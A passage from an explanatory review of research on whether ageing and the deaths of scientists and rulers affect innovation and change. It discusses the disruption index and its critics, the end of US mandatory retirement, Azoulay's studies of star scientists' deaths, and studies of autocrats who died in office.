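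The 2022 manuscript gives more detail on about 1.1 million scientists who published for at least twenty years. The age of the work they cited rose faster among those who had their greatest success early than among those who had it late, probably because scientists known for one discovery have reasons to keep working on related topics. Scientists who moved to another institution, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited newer work. The average reference was 12.7 years old in mathematics and 7.1 in computer science. Citing old work may not be a defect, especially in mathematics, where proven theorems remain valid.

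Cui and colleagues also tried to measure whether older scientists resist new ideas. For the 2022 manuscript they ran a neural network over 236 million citations and counted a citation as critical if it was meant to contrast or compare. These citations went disproportionately to authors younger than the critic, and the share of papers containing at least one rose by about 15 percent over thirty years of a career. However, comparing two works doesn't necessarily mean criticizing either. For the 2026 study, annotators labelled 20,000 citations by a stricter standard, counting one as critical only if the citing author challenged, questioned or explicitly disagreed with the cited work. Senior scientists who checked a sample of 100 agreed with 89 percent of the labels. Even under this standard, the count doesn't measure whether the criticism was correct, so an experienced scientist who finds real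 errors in weak new papers would be counted the same way as one who defends a theory that is losing support.

The manuscript finds that new topics tend to arrive in a field more slowly when a larger share of its scientists have careers of at least twenty years. The age of a field's scientists predicted its later turnover of topics much better than turnover predicted their later age. This is evidence that the aging came first, but something else, such as a field running out of good problems, could cause both. The three authors wrote that they could not identify causal mechanisms.

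### The disruption index

The best-known claim of the 2026 study is that scientists produce more "novel" but less "disruptive" work as they age. Cui and colleagues call a paper novel if it connects ideas for the first time, measured by how unusual its combination of references is. They call it disruptive if it replaces established ideas, measured by whether later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on.

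The disruption index, usually written D, uses three counts of later papers. Let a be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Then

D = (a - b) / (a + b + c)

D runs from -1 to 1. The idea is that when a paper makes its sources obsolete, many later papers will cite it without citing the sources, because their authors no longer need them. Suppose three later papers cite a new paper but not its sources, two cite both, and five cite only the sources. D is then (3 - 2)/10, or 0.1.

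Suppose the same paper had cited only sources that no other paper cites. The five papers that cited only the old sources drop out of the count, and the two that cited both now count as citing only the paper. D becomes 5/5, the highest possible score, even though the paper's findings are the same.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) replied to the study in June, in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They point out that a paper needs very few citations to score well. If two later papers cite it alone and one cites it with its sources, D is 0.33. They also examined the data behind the study's comparison of countries. Cui and colleagues had contrasted China and India, which have young scientific workforces and many disruptive papers, with the United States and United Kingdom, whose workforces are older. Larrègue and Gingras labelled the countries at the top of the chart,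 which the study had left unlabelled. The two highest were Iraq, where 57.5 percent of papers had a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56 percent. India came 26th, with 34.3 percent, and China 66th, with 26.9 percent.

Age can't explain these gaps. Authors' average career age was 5.2 years in Iraq, 5.5 in Nigeria and 5.4 in China, yet the share of disruptive papers in Iraq and Nigeria was about twice that in China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may partly reflect the circumstances of small or poorly funded research systems, or authors replacing internationally known references with local ones, as in the example above. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged 2,608 authors each, and the ten lowest averaged 40,348. But across all countries, the correlation between the number of authors and the share of disruptive papers was only -0.20, so size explains little of the variation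 by itself.

Referencing habits differ between countries, but they also change during a career, so the index may be unreliable within a single career too. This matters for the study's central result, which is that among 64,385 scientists who published for 40 years or more, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell sharply with career age in every field. A scientist with thirty years of publications has many papers of their own to cite, and later work from the same group will often cite the new paper together with the old ones. That lowers D whatever the new paper contains. Larrègue and Gingras also cite a 2026 study in which disruption scores did not match researchers' own assessments of their work.

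Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2023), in *Invention and the Life Course*, found a similar pattern in patents, where disruptiveness fell with the inventor's age and originality rose. This suggests that the career pattern in citations is real, but it isn't independent evidence about innovation, because their measure of disruptiveness also uses citations. Packalen and Bhattacharya's study of text better supports the idea that younger scientists try newer things, because it doesn't depend on citations.

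Larrègue and Gingras also object to the assumption that citing recent work is better. Sociologists still cite Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim more than almost anyone, and whether this holds sociology back is an open question. Gingras was less cautious in 2008, when he and his co-authors on the Quebec study took an ageing bibliography as a sign of distance from the research front.

### Scientists who change fields

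In June 2026, two members of Cui's team returned to the subject in *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026), which examines why some scientists stay innovative for longer than others. The team used the disruption index again and did not respond to Larrègue and Gingras. Their data covered 49 million publications by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020.

They sorted scientists by how quickly they entered new fields. If F is the number of fields a scientist has published in after N papers, F grows roughly as N raised to a power β. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers brought about 65 percent more fields. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, with a β of 0.23, a doubling brought about 17 percent more. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, disruption fell with age in every group. But the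 quarter with the highest β, the generalists, were more disruptive throughout their careers, and late in their careers they were about as disruptive as specialists were at the start of theirs.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a scientist who enters a new field becomes a newcomer again, which would be Mannheim's fresh contact in mid-career. The generalists' most cited references also tended to date from later in their careers than specialists' did. However, the team calculated β from the whole career, including the late papers whose disruptiveness it was meant to explain. The study can't show that moving an ageing specialist to a new field would have the same effect, because people who change fields may differ from others in many ways. Their references may also differ in ways that raise D.

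Generalists publish fewer papers, and their share among scientists starting a career fell substantially over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. Students also tend to resemble their supervisors in how widely they range. So in this case the arrival of new scientists seems to have moved science away from the wide-ranging work that Lin and colleagues associate with lasting innovation.

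### The end of compulsory retirement in the United States

If ageing scientists slow a field down, a mandatory retirement age should speed it up. Cui and colleagues looked for this effect in the United States, where, until the end of 1993, universities could force tenured professors to retire at 70. They used British scientists as the comparison group.

Congress ended mandatory retirement for professors. Steimer wrongly attributes the change to a Supreme Court ruling of 1994, and Larrègue and Gingras repeat the mistake. According to the National Research Council's *Ending Mandatory Retirement for Tenured Faculty* (1991), a 1967 law protected some private-sector workers against age discrimination but allowed compulsory retirement at 65. Congress raised that age to 70 in 1978, with a temporary exemption for universities that ran out in 1982. The *Age Discrimination in Employment Amendments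 of 1986* removed the upper age limit for almost all workers. Section 6 let universities keep retiring tenured professors at 70, but only until it expired on 31 December 1993.

The senators who debated the exemption were in effect arguing about Planck's principle. Daniel Moynihan, who wanted the exemption to last 12 or 15 years, said that universities needed a balance of old and new faculty to stay innovative, and that most new posts came from retirements. Others considered compulsory retirement discriminatory because it was based on people's age rather than their work.

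The end of mandatory retirement affected fewer professors than this debate might suggest. In *Did the elimination of mandatory retirement affect faculty retirement?*, Ashenfelter and Card found that retirement rates at ages 70 and 71 fell by two-thirds after the change, to about the rate at 69. But Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, note that in the same data only half of the professors employed at 65 were still employed at 69, both before and after the change. The change could therefore delay retirement only for those who remained.

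Cui and colleagues concluded that the end of compulsory retirement caused American scientists to cite older literature than British ones. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and was about 0.3 years. They also extended the comparison beyond its original ten years. In the study's own data, the two countries began to diverge around 1989, before the law changed in 1994, and there was no visible break that year. In a second database covering natural science, engineering and medicine, the average age of references from 1995 to 2024 was 9.9 years in the United Kingdom and 10 in the United States.

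Some of their other points are weaker. They note that references have been getting older for a century in both countries, but comparing countries is meant to remove trends they share, so this alone doesn't refute the comparison. They also note that France, Germany and Switzerland still have compulsory retirement for professors and score no higher on disruption than the United States. But they argue that the disruption index does not measure innovation, so this is a problem only for people who trust the index.

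The effect may also be too large for the law to have caused. If references age by a month for each year of a career, the average scientist would have to be three to four years further into a career to raise the age of references by 0.3 years. Fons-Rosen and colleagues found that the mean age of American chemistry professors rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010, or about 1.4 years in every five. A law that kept on some professors over 70 could hardly have added more than three years to the average of all American authors by 1999. It could have had this large an effect only if the professors who stayed also changed what many younger colleagues cited. The findings on reviewers make that possible, but the timing of the divergence makes another cause more likely.

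### How much a retirement age can do

Fons-Rosen and colleagues built a demographic model from the directories of American chemistry departments to find out why professors had grown older. The main cause was changes in hiring, which explain about half of the ageing. In the 1960s, when federal money and student numbers were rising, universities hired three new professors for each one who retired. After the boom ended, this large cohort grew old. Hiring and later retirement together explain nearly 80 percent of the ageing. Later entry into the profession, which economists have attributed to the growing amount a scientist must learn, explains between a fifth and a quarter.

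Growth can renew a field without removing anyone. Suppose 2.5 percent of a field leaves each year, as in the earlier arithmetic, but three newcomers arrive for each departure. The gap between the field and its newcomers then halves in about nine years instead of 27. By then the field has grown by more than half, so no institution can keep this up for long, and when growth eventually slows, the workforce is left unusually old.

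Changing the retirement age has much less effect. Cambridge University required its academics to retire at 67, partly to create vacancies. *Is the EJRA proportionate and therefore justified?* (2024), a critical review of that policy, starts from an average career of 27 years and assumes that people would work three years longer without the rule. On those figures, the rule would create about 11 percent more vacancies. But at least half of all vacancies arise for other reasons, and about half of those who reach 67 would retire anyway, which reduces the increase to 2.75 percent. If people would stay only one more year, the increase is 0.75 percent.

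In the replacement formula, a group with 27-year careers closes half the gap to its newcomers in about 18 years. An effect of 2.75 percent on vacancies shortens that by about six months. The critic's assumptions tend to produce a small estimate, but even the full 11 percent would shorten it by only about two years. An average over all professors may understate the importance of the few who control grants, journals and appointments. Compulsory retirement doesn't necessarily remove them from power, because they can still publish, review papers and advise committees.

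## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies: studies from 2010 to 2019

Death removes a scientist from the field completely, which a retirement age does not. The date of a sudden death is also unrelated to how the scientist's field was developing, so economists can treat it as a natural experiment, a chance event that stands in for a treatment nobody could assign. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several colleagues first measured what co-authors lose when a leading scientist dies, and later studied who takes up the subject.

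### What collaborators lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) examines 112 star scientists in the American life sciences who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger. Stars met at least one of seven criteria based on funding, citations, patents or honours, as about 5 percent of the profession did. The 112 stars had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The study matched 96 percent of these co-authors with a comparable researcher who had worked with a star who did not die.

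After the star's death, the co-authors' yearly output, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited, fell by about 8 percent relative to the comparison group. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was about 5 percent. The decline became statistically significant three to four years after the death, and output never recovered, which makes grief an unlikely cause. The team also gave the comparison researchers invented dates of death and found no effect.

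Azoulay and colleagues then tried to identify what the co-authors had lost. If the star had supplied a skill that joint projects needed, close and recent collaborators should have suffered most, but they did only slightly worse than the others, and the difference was not significant. If the star had used influence to help co-authors, the loss should have been larger for former trainees and for co-authors of stars with ties to the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Neither factor made a significant difference.

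Co-authors lost more output when their subject was closer to the star's, which the team measured by the overlap in subject keywords between their separate papers. The quarter of co-authors with the most overlap lost about 17 percent of their output, and the rest lost about 6.5 percent, a gap that was only just statistically significant. The loss also seemed larger when other scientists had cited the star heavily, but not when the star had held unusually large grants. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out some kinds of patronage, such as a star's influence with journal editors.

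The deaths of less eminent people have similar effects. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. These inventors had applied for an average of only 2.5 patents each. They compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors' earnings were 4 percent lower, and their citation-weighted patents 15 percent lower, than they otherwise would have been.

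Disruption at the employer could not explain the loss, and most of the missing patents were ones the survivor would have made with the dead inventor. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to "team-specific capital", the skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within one partnership. Two people build it up by working together, so the survivor has to start again even with an equally able replacement. For comparison, they cite Waldinger's 2011 study of the Jewish scientists whom the Nazi government dismissed. Losing a co-author of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

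### Knowledge that goes with the person

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but haven't written down. New techniques in biology often stay partly tacit long after their discovery and pass from person to person within close teams. This would explain why a star scientist's papers do not make up for their absence.

*Isolating Personal Knowledge Spillovers* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück, 2023) separates an inventor's personal influence on later citations from the influence of the patent itself. It uses 1,621 American patents on which exactly one inventor died between the application and the grant, and whose surviving inventors all lived in other cities. If an inventor in Stanford died and a co-inventor in Berkeley survived, any difference between the two places in later citations could not come from the invention, because the patent was the same in both places.

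When one of a patent's inventors died, the patent received about 26 percent fewer citations within 20 miles of that inventor's home than within 20 miles of a surviving co-inventor's home. The gap shrank with distance and over time, and it also appeared among inventors who died at 60 or younger. The count excluded citations by the inventors themselves, so the gap reflects fewer citations by other people nearby. Inventions therefore spread partly through inventors explaining them to people nearby, which stops when the inventor dies.

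Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined a new sample of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, with 9,263 pairs of a dead scientist and a co-author. For each pair they calculated a distance d, from 0 for identical expertise to 1 for entirely different expertise, from the journals in which the two had published. They suggest that a co-author's loss has two parts:

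L(d) = wS (1 - d)^α + wC d^β

The first term represents the tacit knowledge that passes between people with similar expertise, and the second represents specialist help the co-author could not easily find elsewhere. The weights wS and wC set how much each matters, and the exponents α and β are greater than 1. If both exponents are 2 and both weights are 1, the loss is 1 at either extreme and 0.5 at the midpoint.

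The number of papers roughly followed this U shape, falling significantly for co-authors with very similar or very different expertise and least for those in between. High-quality output fell significantly only for co-authors with similar expertise, as the formula predicts if wC is close to zero. Si and Wang describe their results as consistent with the model but do not claim to have tested it directly.

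Together, these studies show a downside of turnover that the replacement formula leaves out, because the formula tracks only which view each person holds. A group that replaces a member may gain a better opinion but lose an ability nobody else had.

### How the 2019 study defined a field

The 2010 study covered only co-authors. At its end, Azoulay and colleagues suggested that when one group of researchers shrinks after a star's death, another may slowly expand to take its place. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying everyone who published on the dead star's subjects.

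The researchers needed to define a field without relying on citations or collaborations, because these were among the things they wanted to measure. They used the related-articles function in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical research. The function scores how similar two articles are, using the words in their titles and abstracts and the subject keywords that professional indexers assign.

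Their list of stars had grown to 12,935 people, again about 5 percent of the profession, and 452 of them had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The team took every article that these 452 had published in their last five years of life as head of the laboratory and last author. For each article, the team counted the articles that PubMed listed as related to it as one subfield.

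The biologist Ira Herskowitz was the last author of 12 articles in the five years before his death in 2003, and so accounts for 12 subfields. One, on how budding yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles, with similarity scores as low as 62 percent. Some were by his collaborators and others by people he may never have met.

The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them. When a star died, a subfield contained on average 76 articles by other people, and the star's collaborators had written about 11 percent of these. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no articles. A subfield in this study is therefore closer to a single research problem than to a discipline, and the results provide little evidence about revolutions like the ones Kuhn described.

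For comparison, the team looked for articles from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The two stars had to be within five years of each other in age, and the two articles had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. For Herskowitz's yeast article, one match was a study of the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matches produced 31,142 control subfields, and the team assigned each one the date of death of the star it was matched to. On that date the control subfields contained 77 articles on average, almost the same as the subfields of the stars who had died, although the team had not matched them on size.

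### The estimate

The team used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the dead stars' subfields with the change in the control subfields around the same date, so that anything affecting both groups cancels out. For example, if outsiders publish 100 papers a year in each group before the death, then 70 a year in the control subfields and 76 in the dead stars' subfields afterwards, the estimated effect is an 8.6 percent increase, even though both groups shrank, because 76 is 8.6 percent more than 70.

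The example is invented, but the raw data followed the same pattern. Publishing in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but the decline was slower in the group where the star had really died. The study's main result is therefore a slower decline, although its summaries describe a surge.

The equation that the team estimated is

E[y(i,t)] = exp( b0 + b1 After(i,t) + b2 After(i,t) × Died(i) + f(Age(i,t)) + year(t) + subfield(i) )

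Here y(i,t) is the number of papers in subfield i in year t. After is 1 in the years following the death, or following the assigned date in a control subfield, and 0 before it. Died is 1 if the star actually died. The next two terms account for how subfields tend to grow and then fade with age, and for the growth of science as a whole. The last term gives each subfield its own baseline, so the team compares each one with its own past. The coefficient b1 captures any change common to both groups after that date, which leaves b2 as the effect of the death. Because the equation is exponential, the percentage change is e^b2 - 1. For papers by people who had never written with the star, b2 was 0.082, an increase of about 8.6 percent.

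This reading holds only if the two groups were following the same trend before the death, and the team found no sign of a difference in the preceding years. They also separated the 185 stars who died suddenly from the 229 who died after a long illness, since a dying star might have time to appoint successors. The main results held for both groups.

### Who leaves and who arrives

Papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the 2010 study. The difference is partly because the 2010 study counted all of the co-authors' papers, and this one counted only papers on the star's subjects. Some of the collaborators probably moved to other topics. NIH grants followed the same pattern as papers, falling by 23 percent for collaborators and rising by 12 percent for everyone else.

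Total publication rose by 5.2 percent, with a margin of error running from a very small fall to a rise of about 11 percent. The total is closer to the outsiders' figure because outsiders write most of the papers. For every 100 papers that would have been written had the scientist lived, collaborators write about 9 instead of 11, and others write about 97 instead of 89. The effects grew over time, and after five years the outsiders' gain fully offset the collaborators' loss. *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), an article from the American Economic Association, which published the study, puts the total rise at about 7 percent. "It's not a revolution", Azoulay said there, "but 7 percent is a lot of papers".

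The team could identify only people who had been on the faculty of an American medical school or had received an NIH grant, so papers by a star's foreign or industrial co-authors could have been counted as outsiders' work. Because those co-authors probably also published less after the star's death, this error is more likely to understate the outsiders' gain than to create it.

The additional papers were unusually influential. The team ranked each paper by citations among all papers published in the same year and estimated the effect separately for each rank.

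| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | -2.8% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% |
| Top 1 percent | +37.7% |

The changes in the lower three quarters are indistinguishable from zero. The increase in the top 1 percent is large, but such papers are rare, and more than a third of the subfields never had one by a non-collaborator. Some of the extra citations may come from the newcomers' previous fields, where colleagues already knew their work.

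The new papers were on the star's central subjects, and the number on more distant topics did not change. But the new papers drew on different sources. Papers that cited no work from within the subfield increased by about 14 percent, while the number that did cite such work stayed the same. Papers that did not cite the star increased by 16 percent, compared with 8 percent for those that did. The growth also came from papers that cited recent work, while the number with older references did not increase.

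The growth came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's competitors within the subfield to take over. The newcomers were not necessarily young. About half of all the articles in the subfields had authors who were new to the subfield but had published elsewhere, and only about 1 percent had authors who were publishing for the first time.

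So the scientists who move in are mostly already established in other fields, not the students Planck had in mind. This is closer to Mannheim's fresh contact in adult life. Death opens the position, but members of existing cohorts fill it, so the field can change within a few years without waiting for a new generation.

### Why outsiders stay away while the star is alive

Azoulay and colleagues think that stars' power to reject grant applications and papers explains little about why outsiders stay out of a field while its star is alive. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results.

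They favour the explanation that a star's reputation deters outsiders. An outsider deciding what to work on sees a dominant figure, expects a poor reception for a different approach, and chooses another subject, even if the star does nothing. To test this, the team divided the subfields at the median of several measures of the star's eminence. Within the more heavily cited half of the stars, they then divided the subfields by how closed each one was and by how much influence the star's surviving collaborators had. The table shows the increase in papers by non-collaborators in each half.

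| Measure | Subfields below the median | Subfields above the median |
|---|---|---|
| *The star's eminence* | | |
| Papers published | 6.1% | 12.3% |
| Citations received | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| NIH funding | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| *How closed the subfield was* | | |
| Similarity of its articles | 22.4% | 6.9% |
| Share of references to its own articles | 17.5% | 10.1% |
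| Tendency to write papers in closed groups | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| *The surviving collaborators' influence* | | |
| Number of editorials they had written | 15.8% | 9.0% |
| Number who had sat on NIH panels | 14.3% | -7.5% |
| Share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19.0% | 8.8% |

The upper rows support the idea of deterrence. More outsiders arrived after the deaths of more eminent stars, so those stars had presumably kept more outsiders away.

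The remaining rows show that fewer outsiders entered a field after the star's death when its researchers already agreed on methods, when they wrote mainly with one another, or when the star's collaborators held positions that controlled funding and publication. A field can therefore keep its leader's approach after the leader dies, much as Jefferson's letter describes laws outliving the people who made them. The team measured how closed a group was by taking every three authors linked by joint papers and counting how often all three had written with one another. They used authorship of editorials to identify journal editors, because lists of past editors were hard to obtain.

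The evidence for these patterns is weaker than for the main result. The team warned that the comparisons show only correlations, since subfields with eminent stars may differ from others in many ways. The differences between more and less closed subfields were not statistically significant. The differences by collaborators' influence all pointed the same way, but some were not significant.

Nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away, so the case for reputation over direct control also depends partly on records, which are incomplete. Panel seats and editorships are on record, but journals rarely reveal who reviewed a paper. Cui and colleagues found that older reviewers push authors towards older references, so a star with no official position could still discourage outsiders through reviews. Funding produced the widest gap of the four measures of eminence. Large grants are a sign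 of reputation, but they also pay for the laboratories and staff that make a star hard to compete with.

### Whether this is error correction

The study shows that a leader's death brings new people, sources and ideas into a subfield. This corrects errors only if the new ideas are more accurate than the old ones.

According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), a field whose members share methods, assumptions and data will often replicate its own findings, because the same mistake can recur in every study. Agreement within such a field is therefore weak evidence that a result is true, and an outsider who uses different methods on the same problem provides a more independent check. The paper gives the 2019 result as an example of how a change in a field's structure can let outsiders in. Deaths may sometimes help science correct itself in this way, probably because the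 newcomers' evidence is better than that of the people they replace, since it does not depend on the same assumptions.

Azoulay and colleagues did not test whether the newcomers contradicted the star, or whether they were right to. They wrote that their findings do not imply that the new papers overturn the accepted view. They also applied a version of the disruption index, which suggested that new ideas rose without displacing the old ones, but the index has faults, so this is only weak evidence. A direct test would take claims that a star had defended and see whether researchers confirmed or rejected them sooner in fields where the star had died. Counts of papers, grants and citations can't replace this test, because a fashionable mistake that spread after a star's death would also raise all three.

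The study found that outsiders arrived in the largest numbers where the star's work had been losing momentum before the death. This suggests that the newcomers were reviving research that had begun to stall, which is a kind of improvement even if nobody had made an error.

But science as a whole may not have gained. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their papers in the star's subfields replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The team did not measure the loss to the fields the newcomers left.

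The study also does not show that science would be better off without stars. In a 2018 revision of their working paper of the same title, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) wrote that stars were unlikely to be "a net negative for scientific progress" but tended to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They added that the newcomers were unusually likely to become stars themselves. Azoulay told the American Economic Association that the contributors being blocked today would later block others.

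The published article adds two arguments for leaders who control entry to a field. A young field may need shared assumptions before it can build on its own results, and the prospect of shaping a field may encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers. The study could not measure either benefit, so it draws no policy conclusions.

### How far the result extends

The median star in the study died at 61, and three-quarters had died by 67. When the team excluded stars who had died at an advanced age, they found that the younger deaths accounted for most of the effect, which was small and uncertain for older stars. This fits poorly with Planck's principle, which is about the ordinary deaths of an older generation. It also gives little support to compulsory retirement at 67 or 70, ages at which the study found little change. Older stars may already have lost the standing that keeps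 outsiders away, or may have arranged their succession, but the study does not show which.

Deaths like these are also rare. There were 452 over 29 years, or about 16 a year among nearly 13,000 stars. Even if each one renewed every subfield the star had worked in, they could account for only a small part of the change in biomedical research. The result is more useful as evidence of how much a living authority holds back than as a measure of how much scientific change results from such deaths.

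Biomedicine may also be unusual. Most of its researchers work in medium-sized laboratories grouped into small, fairly independent subfields, so an outsider with a grant can enter a subfield without much equipment. In particle physics, a few very large teams control the machines, and Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over when a leader dies. In subjects where people work alone, such as pure mathematics, a leader may have less power to deter anyone. In the tenth of biomedical subfields that relied most on clinical trials, which need large organisations, the team found effects of similar size, but the smaller sample left them uncertain.

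The result was much the same when the team combined all of a star's subfields into one, though the fall in collaborators' papers was smaller. In a simpler linear model, the outsiders' gain was about 12 percent. Several teams using different data on scientists and inventors have also found that collaborators produce less after a death. But as of late 2026, no other team appears to have repeated the test on whole fields (Si and Wang's new sample covers only co-authors), so the evidence that outsiders revive a field still comes from a single study. There seems to be no detailed published critique of that study.

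## Whether the deaths of rulers and of generations change politics and opinion

Economists were using sudden deaths to study rulers several years before Azoulay and colleagues used them to study scientists. Coups and elections often remove a ruler when the economy is already in trouble, so a change in growth afterwards may not be caused by the new ruler. Deaths from illness or accident avoid this problem and serve as natural experiments. There is no such experiment for public opinion, because people die every day and no single death changes average opinion. Sociologists instead interview the same people several times to see whether they change their minds.

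### Rulers who died in office

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) covers 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded 28 assassinations, since a failing economy can prompt one, and studied the 57 deaths from illness or accident for which they had enough data. For each death, they compared average yearly growth in income per person in the five years before the year of death with growth in the five years after it.

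Growth always differs somewhat between one five-year period and the next. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of T years has a variance of 2σ²/T by chance alone. In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, so with T at 5 a difference of 3.8 points would be ordinary. Jones and Olken therefore squared the change around each of the Z deaths, divided it by its chance variance and took the average:

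J = (1/Z) Σ (change)² / (2σ²/T)

If leaders make no difference to growth, J should be about 1. If they do, and a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's, J should be about 1 + Tθ²/σ², where θ is the extra yearly growth under a leader one standard deviation better than average. J was 1.31, which implies that θ is about 1.5 percentage points. If leaders made no difference, a J at least that high would occur 5.7 percent of the time. For a rank-based test with fewer assumptions, the figure was 1.7 percent. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates of death back by five or six years, and the effect disappeared.

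So leaders matter to growth, but on average their deaths do not improve it. The average change after a death was -0.1 percentage points. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. China grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 percent afterwards. Since the average is close to zero, losses in other countries must have roughly offset these gains. Neither the leader's age nor the length of their rule predicted whether growth would rise or fall.

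If each successor is drawn at random from the same pool, an unusually bad ruler will usually be followed by a better one, and an unusually good ruler by a worse one. Death then removes the best rulers' successes at the same rate as the worst rulers' mistakes. It is also hard to tell good rulers from bad ones. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few of the estimates were statistically significant.

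Jones and Olken's effect came from autocracies. J was 1.62 around the deaths of 29 autocrats, which implies a θ of 2.1 points, and exactly 1 around the deaths of 22 leaders of democracies. Among the autocracies, growth changed sharply after nine deaths in countries without political parties, while Jones and Olken detected no effect after 15 deaths in countries with parties. Inflation also shifted after autocrats died, but they found no unusual change in wars.

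These groups are small, and a result of "no effect" could mean either that the leader had little power over the economy or that the party chose a successor much like the predecessor. In the second case, the test would find nothing even if leaders mattered a great deal. Jones and Olken also pointed out that democratic institutions might have stopped Machel's policies, but might equally have stopped the reforms of Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in China two years after Mao's death.

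### Why regimes outlast their rulers

Besides economic policy, a ruler's death might change the regime itself, meaning the group in power and the rules by which it governs. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article on this question by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The table gives the figures from their summary, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, on the political science site Good Authority.

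| Outcome | After a natural death in office | After another kind of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact after five years | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Of the regimes that fell, share followed by a new autocracy | 70% | 54% |

The right-hand column makes death look more stabilising than it is, because many of the other exits were coups and revolts, which are often meant to bring the regime down. A fairer comparison would be with regimes whose rulers stayed alive, and the table allows a rough version of it. In the first year after a ruler's death, 13 percent of regimes fell. Among those that survived, about 3 percent a year fell over the next four. A ruler's death therefore does seem to weaken a regime for a while, though the gap probably overstates the effect because the weakest regimes would have fallen first.

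Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this stability to the people around the ruler. By the time a ruler dies of old age or illness, these people have had many years to rebel and have chosen not to. Their income and safety depend on the regime, and a fight over the succession would put both at risk, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a candidate, even one few of them would have picked first.

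A strong party makes it easier for the elite to agree on a successor because it gives them an established way to choose one. When the leader died, 6 percent of dictatorships with institutions of this kind collapsed, compared with 22 percent of highly personalised ones. But a written succession rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate. Power went instead to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and two months later the political system was still intact.

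Most autocrats avoid naming an heir, who could gather supporters and take over early, but this often makes the succession harder. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan did choose a successor. In 2019, after 29 years as president, he handed the office to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and stayed on as chair of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and had some of his allies arrested.

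In the replacement formula, the death of a ruler is a very small amount of turnover. If a regime rests on 200 senior officials and one of them dies, the other 199 choose the newcomer. They will usually choose someone who shares their outlook, so p, the share of newcomers with a different view, stays close to zero. Hume's argument about overlapping generations applies especially strongly here, because the survivors choose the newcomer as well as surround them.

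Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *After Putin* (2022) covers rulers who had held power for 20 years or more and left office, by death or otherwise, between 1992 and 2019. In the year after they left, the same regime was still in power in 45 percent of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31 percent, and democracy had followed in 24 percent. Among rulers who had served less than 20 years, democracy followed in 48 percent of cases. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the difference to the lasting damage that long-serving rulers do to stay in power, such as sidelining competent officials and weakening any organisation that could oppose them.

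Repression does tend to ease in the five years after such a ruler leaves, most of all after personalist rulers, who concentrate power in their own hands. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz caution that this may be a return to normal, since repression usually rises towards the end of a long rule. Even so, a death can end this kind of harm, because a ruler's last and harshest measures serve that ruler's own survival and a successor may not need them.

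### The delayed effect of a dictator's death in richer countries

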